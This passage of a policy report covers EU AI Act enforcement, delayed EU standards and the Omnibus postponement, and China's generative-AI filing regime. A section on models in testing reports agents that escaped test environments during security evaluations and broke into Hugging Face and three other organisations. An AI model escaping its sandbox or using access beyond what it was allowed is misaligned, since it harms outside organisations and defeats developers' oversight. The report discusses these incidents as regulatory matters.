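Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

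Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it must still meet the same duties under the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission's guidelines warned companies in this position to expect more requests for information. The Commission also said it could take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

Signing seems to have changed who receives safety information more than it changed the safety work itself. Meta had published its own framework in February 2025, so companies on both sides of the dispute already had written rules. Signatories also promised to send unredacted frameworks and model reports to a regulator by fixed dates, where previously they had chosen what to publish and when. It is harder to say whether this made any model safer, since the reports are confidential.

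Signing did not keep regulators away either. OpenAI and Anthropic are signatories, and they are the two companies the Commission has pursued hardest.

### A year of duties without enforcement

Between August 2025 and August 2026, developers had to comply, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine them. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a developer went through how the company assessed and reduced risk. The Commission says in its guidance that these dialogues remain its "first tool of choice" now that it has stronger ones, and that they may intensify.

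The dialogues had at least two visible results. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 before they told the public, as officials confirmed in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet penalise companies for not reporting, so this is a fairly clear case of anticipatory compliance. The dialogues also affected which developers later received formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of advanced models had not received one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

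Informal pressure worked less well on the training-data summary. This duty is among the easiest in the Act to meet, since it requires a completed template and no change to the model. Euractiv found that many developers published only sketchy information and some published none. Their reluctance probably comes more from the risk of copyright claims than from the work of writing a summary. The Commission eventually sent formal requests to companies that had not published the completed template or had ignored its informal questions.

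There is no public example of a dialogue that moved a release date or made a company change a model. The dialogues were private, so unreported cases may exist.

### What the Commission can do now

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- get access to a model and evaluate it
- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
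- fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

Three percent of turnover exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million, so the percentage sets the maximum fine for every large developer. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, according to a law firm's note on the legal site Mondaq. Businesses that build products on a model can also file complaints against its developer, and the Commission can use these to open an inquiry.

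The Act's power to restrict or recall a model is, on paper, as strong as the one the Garante used against ChatGPT, but it seems likely to take longer to use. The Garante acted first and investigated afterwards, whereas the AI Office normally starts by asking questions, evaluates the model itself if the answers are inadequate, and only then considers measures. A developer may release another model or two in the meantime.

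The AI Office is also small. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Ireland's DPC has about twice as many people in total, although it oversees far more companies. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that campaigns for stronger enforcement, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and expects its first three to six months to set the tone for years.

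The Commission is trying to rely less on what developers tell it. etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026) reported that the Commission is building secure test environments where it can examine the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. A 60-member panel of independent scientists also advises the AI Office.

The Commission sent its first formal requests little more than three weeks after the powers began. Euractiv reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Virkkunen announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. The Commission told reporters that more than 30 companies had received one. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć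 nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of advanced models got questions on safety and about twenty companies got questions on copyright. Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The safety questions covered how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluation should be done. This guidance may matter more than the questions, because the Code leaves developers a lot of room to decide what counts as an adequate evaluation, and the office that judges compliance has now told about ten leading developers what it expects.

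Virkkunen also told the German news agency dpa that a company calling its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 2026). This could backfire if officials apply it literally, because the Code depends on developers reporting their test results candidly, and a developer that expects its warnings to count against it has a reason to soften them.

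### Models that are still in testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had left its test environment during a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during similar tests. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyberattack, so these are in substance the events the Act is meant to address.

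Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to the incidents at all, because the companies were testing. Under Article 2(8), as quoted by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception concerns planned trials outside a laboratory, and an agent that gets out by itself is hard to describe as a planned trial.

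Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reported a different reading from a Commission official. On this view, the Act does not apply during the test but starts to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. The reading has practical appeal, because a law against large-scale harm would be odd if it ignored harm that outsiders had already suffered. But it is harder to find in the text, because Article 2(8) depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, not on where the damage occurs.

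The Commission has a stronger argument, which people familiar with the case described to Bloomberg. The incidents could show that the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research. Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic both had systemic-risk models on the European market in July. If the safety work on those models used the same weak test environments, or made the same faulty assumptions about what agents would do in them, the Commission could bring a case about the released models and use the escapes as evidence, without having to show that the Act covered the models that escaped.

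How much this helps the Commission depends on which models were involved. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, and argues that companies can't assume a model they keep in-house is out of the Act's reach. The Commission's guidelines partly support this argument because, according to the law firm Freshfields, they treat some internal use of a model as placing it on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties, but the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research and development before release.

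Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as exempting work only until a model is deployed, whether internally or externally, though it acknowledges that how the exemption applies to general-purpose models is uncertain. If OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for ordinary work when it attacked Hugging Face, the case for the exemption would look much weaker than if they had only run it in evaluations.

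The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened after the duties took effect but before the Commission could impose fines, so the companies could argue that it can't penalise them for that period. A case about risk management that stayed inadequate after 2 August would avoid this problem, which is another reason for the Commission to base its case on the companies' procedures and use the attacks as evidence.

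The duty to report incidents is unclear for similar reasons. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but its definition mainly covers death, injury, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A break-in that exposes data without causing any of these harms may not qualify. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on a further incident involving the software platform RubyGems, and the Commission's spokesperson confirmed this but said that the Commission and OpenAI were in contact about it. The legal scholar Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

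The Commission has kept going despite the doubts about its powers. In *AI must remain under human direction*, Constantin (2026) wrote in October, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. By December the Commission had sent each company two requests and had received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or in January if the decision slipped. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

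OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a week after the Commission's first requests, and GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Commission received the replies. An inquiry at this stage does not stop a company from releasing models. It could affect releases only later, if officials order the company to change how it tests its models or if the company wants to look careful while they read its files.

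The outcome also matters for other developers. If the exemption covers everything a developer does before release, a company can keep a dangerous model in the laboratory for months, running it as an agent with access to real computers, and have to do little more than notify the Commission. The Act would then mainly set conditions for launching in Europe. If the Commission wins, its rules would also apply during development, and developers would have to secure their test environments to a standard that a regulator can check. That could slow work before a release more than any model report does, but it would also cover the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened.

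## Technical standards that were late and the deadline that moved

When the European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, developers had had a code of practice for a year. The EU had planned to apply most of the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, from the same day. But the technical standards that would have explained how to comply with those rules were not ready. Six days before the deadline, a new law took effect that postponed the high-risk rules by at least a year.

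### How a standard turns a goal into a test

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have put only "essential requirements" in product legislation and left the technical details to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Someone then has to decide how to measure the accuracy of a program that ranks CVs, on what data, and how much error is too much.

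The Commission requests a standard from one or more of three recognised organisations. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Their experts write a draft, the national bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission checks that the result matches the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and anyone who follows it then has a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, this moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the product breaks the law. A company may still ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, whereas China uses a standard as a test that a chatbot must pass before public launch.

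Without a standard, the duty still applies, but nobody knows exactly what satisfies it. Andreas Splittgerber, a technology lawyer, said in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) that the statute defines outcomes and the standards are supposed to give companies a clear list of how to reach them. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives radio equipment as a precedent. Until the EU harmonised a standard for certain cybersecurity duties in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying a notified body, an officially authorised independent assessor, because they could not assess their own products.

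The AI Act creates that problem for fewer companies. Among the stand-alone uses on its high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can need an outside assessor. The seller of a CV-ranking tool assesses its own product whether or not a standard exists, so the lack of standards did not keep the tool off the market. But the seller had to guess what an inspector would accept, and the inspector had no agreed measure on which to base a fine.

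### Five years at JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission requested standards in May 2023, more than a year before lawmakers published the final Act, so the experts began writing them for a law that was still changing. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the committee missed the April 2025 deadline, and in June the Commission updated the request with a new deadline of August 2025, which the committee also missed.

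Smith attributes the delay to the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the organisations writing them, and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. For some requirements there was also no established practice to write down. The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, because the Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the Act's. Other industries have waited longer. The revision of one European cement standard has taken more than ten years. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults with a view to revising its standardisation regulation* (2025) described delay as the EU's main problem with standards generally.

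In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by asking JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups made final comments. The boards also allowed a draft to skip the last stage, the Formal Vote, if national bodies had approved it in the earlier public consultation, the Enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gives the target as the fourth quarter of 2026 and calls the measures exceptional and temporary. Two weeks earlier the boards had put off new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

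Many of the specialists objected. In *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that critics thought the decision broke the organisations' own rules. The leaders of several AI standards projects asked for the usual consensus process back in a letter carried by MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, noted that the fast-tracked drafts included those on datasets and bias, where the experts found it hardest to agree. The committee's chair responded with a plan for carrying out the decision that took account of the concerns.

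The objection is strongest on the handling of comments. When a draft skips the Formal Vote, JTC 21 leaves the comments from the Enquiry for the next version. An expert could spot a mistake and still see it published, and companies could rely on the faulty text until a revision came out. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but it says it may not interfere in the technical content while the experts are drafting. Skipping the vote therefore leaves more of the checking to the end, when the Commission is under pressure to approve the standard.

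Agreement also matters more for these standards than for a plug or a cable, because the people drafting them have to make choices about people's rights. For example, deciding how to measure bias in a hiring tool partly decides who gets a fair chance at a job. The European Ombudsman raised this in an inquiry that began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group had found that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). It wanted the experts' affiliations and the minutes published. The Commission replied that seven of its officials followed the work as observers and that the drafting was a private activity. Consensus in such a committee was never the same as public agreement, but the usual process gave trade unions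 and consumer groups more chances to object.

### The first standard takes effect

The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, is now in force as a harmonised standard. The working group agreed on its text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the first day of the meeting at which the boards approved the shortcuts. The Enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. A formal approval vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, so the standard apparently went through the stage the boards had offered to skip. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. The European Parliament's timeline also lists one harmonised standard from that month.

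Although nobody in the working group opposed the text, it took exactly a year to gain legal effect. OpenAI released at least four leading models in that time. The first standard took about 41 months from the Commission's request in May 2023, a month longer than the AI Act took from proposal to entry into force.

EN 18286 covers one of the ten areas in the request, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in announcing that the standard "changes everything". The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which covers how a company that sells high-risk systems controls and documents its work. ANEC, a consumer organisation that contributed to the standard, values it for turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify. But a company with excellent procedures still has to work out for itself how accurate or fair its software must be.

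In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the drafts on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and datasets as under development, and they still were in October. The risk management draft is probably the most important, since every high-risk system needs a risk management process. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), collected comments on it until 9 July, and Germany's consultation ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the draft then takes as long as EN 18286 took after its Enquiry, almost nine months, the Commission would cite it around August 2027. The draft will therefore miss the late 2026 target unless the shortcut saves far more time than it has so far.

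### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025, a month after the boards' decision, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The Digital Omnibus on AI, as the proposal was called, was part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law. Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July. The process took eight months, which is very fast for an EU law, partly because the amendments were limited and everyone involved faced the same fixed date.

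| Duty | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
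| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

The lawmakers wrote in the preamble that they moved the deadline mainly because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) also cites heavy outside pressure on the EU to reduce the burden of its rules on technology companies. The Commission missed a 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Andrews in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. It published a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), twelve days after the agreement to delay the high-risk rules.

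Supporters of the delay argue that companies can't sensibly spend money on compliance before they know what it involves. EU banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the postponement (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) called the original date unrealistic for many businesses. The lawmakers said that keeping the original date could have raised costs significantly, and that the new dates did not lower the level of protection.

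That last claim is hard to accept for the people the rules are meant to protect. The Mondaq article gives the example of a sandwich chain that must follow detailed rules on hygiene and allergens, while the software that screens its job applicants operates under no equivalent regime. Equality and data protection law still apply to that software, but applicants must wait another sixteen months for duties written specifically for it. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the wider package a major rollback of digital protections. Some changes go beyond timing. AI in machinery moved from the high-risk chapter to the EU's machinery law, and companies now only have to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

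Roccia, who runs the European arm of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had a different complaint. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia called the moving deadline "clunky and uncertain". The Commission had first wanted the rules to start once it declared that the standards and other support were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the governments fixed the dates instead. This gives companies more certainty, but if JTC 21 is late again, the rules will start without the remaining standards unless the EU postpones them again. Because the EU has already postponed them once, it will find it harder to convince companies that the date is final.

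The strongest argument against the delay is that the Omnibus gave companies sixteen more months to launch hiring and credit tools that may escape the rules for years. Under the Act, a high-risk system that a company puts on the market before the start date does not have to meet the new requirements unless its design changes significantly.

### What the delay changed for developers

The postponement changed very little for companies that train models. The high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, so they apply to a recruitment product built on a model but not to the model's launch. OpenAI or Google would be subject to these rules if they sold their own hiring tool. The Omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising most products that a company builds on its own model.

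Fast release cycles could still shorten the exemption for older products. A company that built a CV-ranking tool on GPT-5 has to move it to another model before OpenAI shuts GPT-5 down this month. The preamble to the Omnibus leaves open whether a switch like that after December 2027 would count as a significant change in design, which would bring the whole product under the rules. If authorities decide that it does, most exemptions would end quickly, because developers tend to retire models within a year or two. Otherwise, a tool could keep its exemption while running on one new model after another.

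The additions in the Omnibus affect developers more directly than the postponement. The ban on sexual imagery covers any image or video generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless its provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Examples in the preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. The preamble also calls for comparing a provider's measures with the state of the art. Lawmakers did not wait for a technical standard, and the ban applied nine months after Parliament and the governments proposed it in March 2026. It has been in force for only a few days, so its effect on products isn't yet visible. But it shows that the EU can regulate a model's behaviour without JTC 21 when it can describe the harm precisely.

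There is little evidence about whether companies kept preparing for the high-risk rules. Guru Sethupathy of Optro, which sells compliance software, told TechTarget that the delay was not "an excuse to wait", and Hogan Lovells and CMS gave their clients similar advice. All three earn money when companies prepare, so their advice is poor evidence of what companies did, though the need for it suggests that some were tempted to stop. There is better evidence for the duty to mark AI-generated content, which was delayed by only four months and only for existing systems. The European Commission reported that by 2 August 2026 more than 180 organisations had signed the code of practice on marking.

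## China's filing requirement before public launch

The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the technical standards were late, but China put its chatbot rules into effect in August 2023, six months before its national cybersecurity standards committee finished the first version of the test. Officials therefore began judging products without one. Any company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the mainland public now needs a filing number first, and regulators had issued 1,245 of them by 31 October 2026.

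### How a filing became an approval

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), opened a register of algorithms in March 2022, at first for software that recommends videos and news. Companies had to file within ten working days after launching a service. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, treats this post-launch deadline as a sign that the register began as simple record-keeping.

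In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated media such as cloned voices and face swaps, extended the duty to file. The CAC had issued them five days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the permits that the deep synthesis rules required, according to 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The newer rules on generative AI took effect two weeks later. Neuillé (2025) therefore seems too harsh in arguing, in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, that ChatGPT made the deep synthesis rules obsolete within a year.

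Those newer rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The CAC published a draft in April 2023 and issued the final text with six other ministries three months later, while the AI Act took 40 months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes China as the only regime that has legislated for each generation of the technology as it arrived, using administrative provisions instead of statutes.

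The speed is a little less impressive because Article 17, the key clause, mostly refers back to the 2022 register. It requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Read with the 2022 rules, this could have meant filing after launch. In practice, the CAC created a second, stricter track for generative models and made companies wait for its acceptance before launching. One lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

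### The procedure, step by step

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the stricter track:

1. The company reports to the CAC's provincial office and collects a form.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares a safety report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
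3. It hands these over with test accounts, some with its content filters on and some with them off.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company changes the documents or the model and submits again.
5. The national CAC repeats the review and the tests. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to begin again.

The unfiltered accounts let officials see what the model itself produces, so a company can't pass just by putting a keyword filter in front of a model with unacceptable output. Lawyers told Bit Wise in spring 2024 that the CAC used outside agencies for some of the testing, and that a company might go through several rounds of retraining. No company formally fails, but testing and retraining can go on for a long time.

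### What the test requires

The current standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) calls it the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

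| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
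| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the state, separatism, violence and false information. Nine cover discrimination, and the rest include violating copyright or privacy and, for sensitive uses such as medicine, giving unreliable answers.

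The last row of the table is the most unusual, because the questions a model must not refuse have to cover China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore has to train its model to give answers that officials will accept, rather than have it decline everything political.

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, and the company writes its own question bank, which it must update every month. The officials' tests are probably harder to prepare for, because the CAC does not publish its questions. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), the forerunner of the standard, had the same pass marks. It also required three responsible managers to sign a report written in-house, though one person could sign in two roles.

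That document told developers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons. None of these is listed among the 31 risks. The test mainly covers what a chatbot says to the public, so passing it reveals little about the dangers that American developers look for under their own safety frameworks.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who translated the 2025 standard, doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

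### How long companies wait

The Guangzhou guide gives no time limit for either review. The best estimate comes from Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, which analysed more than 6,000 filings made up to November 2025. Approval typically takes two to five months for a model that a company has trained or tuned itself, and two to three months for a product that uses someone else's model unchanged, though both times vary a good deal.

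The wait for the first chatbots was at the long end of that range or beyond it. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone 168 days later, on 31 August, the same day as several rivals. But the Interim Measures had been in force for only 16 of those days, and Baidu may have needed part of the time to improve the product and find enough computing power. The Chinese news site 36kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed filing by May 2024. Officials were not necessarily blocking the rest, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to launch them.

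The CAC's regular announcements show how much the system has grown since. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) covers the 2025 figures, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers early 2026. Two Yicai reports, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), cover the summer. The latest figures are in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

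| Period | New filings | Total filings | New registrations (lighter track) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 |

The last column counts apps that call a model with its own filing. Their developers register with the provincial office and don't have to submit a safety assessment. The CAC approved more full filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the totals don't show whether each company waits less.

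### New versions under old filings

Developers rarely file again when they update a model. Qian found that the register lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, the many versions of Alibaba's Qwen share another, and those of Moonshot's Kimi share a third. Article 17 mentions modifying a filing, but in September and October 2026 the CAC recorded a change to only one filing. The 2025 standard leaves updates to the company, which must repeat its in-house assessment after an "important" update and keep the record, but the standard does not define "important".

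This is probably the main reason the system is compatible with fast releases. If every version needed its own review of two to five months, the review would often take longer than the nine weeks that separated OpenAI's leading models in 2026, and a Chinese developer's model could be out of date by the day it was approved.

DeepSeek could release R1 immediately in January 2025 because it already had a filing. Other companies then rushed to put R1 into their own products or to build competitors, but those that needed a new filing had to wait. Approvals of products using existing models jumped about three months after R1's release, and approvals of new models about six months after. Some of that gap was ordinary development time, but the pattern fits Qian's estimates of how long the review takes.

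Filing dates are hard to match with launches for most other leading models, because one entry covers years of versions. Z.ai and MiniMax filed nearly a year before most rival start-ups, which Qian attributes to technical readiness and a better grasp of the rules.

### What falls outside the requirement

Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits them to services for the mainland public. The April 2023 draft had been broader. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, explain that the ministries responded to public comments by excluding research and in-house use, which spared developers most of the compliance work during training and let companies use AI tools internally without worrying about the rules. Four lawful routes follow from this:

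- **Internal use.** A company can run an unfiled model for its own staff. The boundary is blurred for business customers, because industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes applied the requirement to products meant only for companies.
- **Services abroad.** A Chinese developer can offer a model to foreign users without filing it. Bit Wise suggested that companies might launch overseas first while they wait for approval at home, but gave no example of one that had.
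- **Downloadable weights.** Weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The Measures regulate services, including those that developers reach through a programming interface, and do not mention publishing weights. A laboratory can therefore apparently post a model for anyone to download on the day it finishes training.
- **Building on a filed model.** An app that calls one needs only the lighter registration.

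A business that downloads an open-weight model and offers it to the Chinese public still has to register the service, or file the model if it has tuned it. The 2024 technical document also told companies to build only on third-party models that had completed filing. These rules let Beijing keep control over what the Chinese public uses, but foreign developers can download a new Chinese model before Beijing has reviewed it.

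Foreign companies can't use the same exemptions to reach Chinese users. Article 20 lets the CAC call for "technical measures" against non-compliant services from abroad, which in practice means blocking them. Foreign companies account for only 0.5% of the generative tools on the register, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*.

### Labels and the changes of 2026

Since 1 September 2025, companies in China have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a mark that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. The mandatory standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), came out six months earlier, so companies knew the format before the duty began. The EU's equivalent duty started eleven months after China's. Unlike the filing requirement, labelling applies to whatever a service generates, so a developer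 can't avoid it by releasing a new version under an old filing.

Officials have had to follow up with enforcement. The February 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports a crackdown on false information that people spread without AI labels. The firm reported in July that the first phase of a wider campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, over twice the number of filings in Qian's dataset. Many of these products may have broken other rules, but the figure suggests that a lot of tools reach the public without going through the register.

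The CAC also extended the filing system to new kinds of products in 2026. Between July and October, ten services that run directly on phones completed filing. These services are harder to monitor remotely, so the 2025 standard requires an on-device module that screens output and keeps logs to upload when the phone connects. Rules on AI that imitates human companionship took effect in July, and one such service had filed by the end of October. China still has no general AI statute, though its economic planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on one.

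### Licence or formality

Scholars disagree about whether the filing is in effect a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, cites lawyers who say that many companies now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that officials turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until the model satisfied them.

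Sheehan's account is more convincing for a company's first public chatbot. The CAC tests the model before launch and can keep it off the market for as long as it likes, which goes far beyond the voluntary testing that American developers have agreed to. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm register and the lighter track for apps. It also nearly fits updates, which companies check themselves and officials seldom see in a new filing.

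Local governments want filings to succeed. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the capital's 200-odd filed models as an economic achievement. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for a filing from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities pay something similar. The rewards probably bring in products that would otherwise not exist, so the rising number of filings is weak evidence that approval has become easier. But the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline the process and cut companies' costs, after one lawyer described the agency as struggling with the volume of filings.

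That leniency could be temporary. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that the balance between control and growth shifts with Beijing's view of its economy and technological position. Officials can already require a new filing for each major version, and doing so would slow Chinese releases far more than the present system does.

The evidence suggests that the filing requirement delays a developer's first public product by some months and adds very little delay after that. The requirement affects content more broadly, since developers must train their models to meet the standard and keep later versions within it. It is much less clear that waits have shortened since 2023, because Trivium's dataset, which includes everything the CAC publishes about each filing, gives the approval date but not the application date. The CAC also doesn't publish unsuccessful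 applications.

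## California and New York: holding developers to their published safety rules

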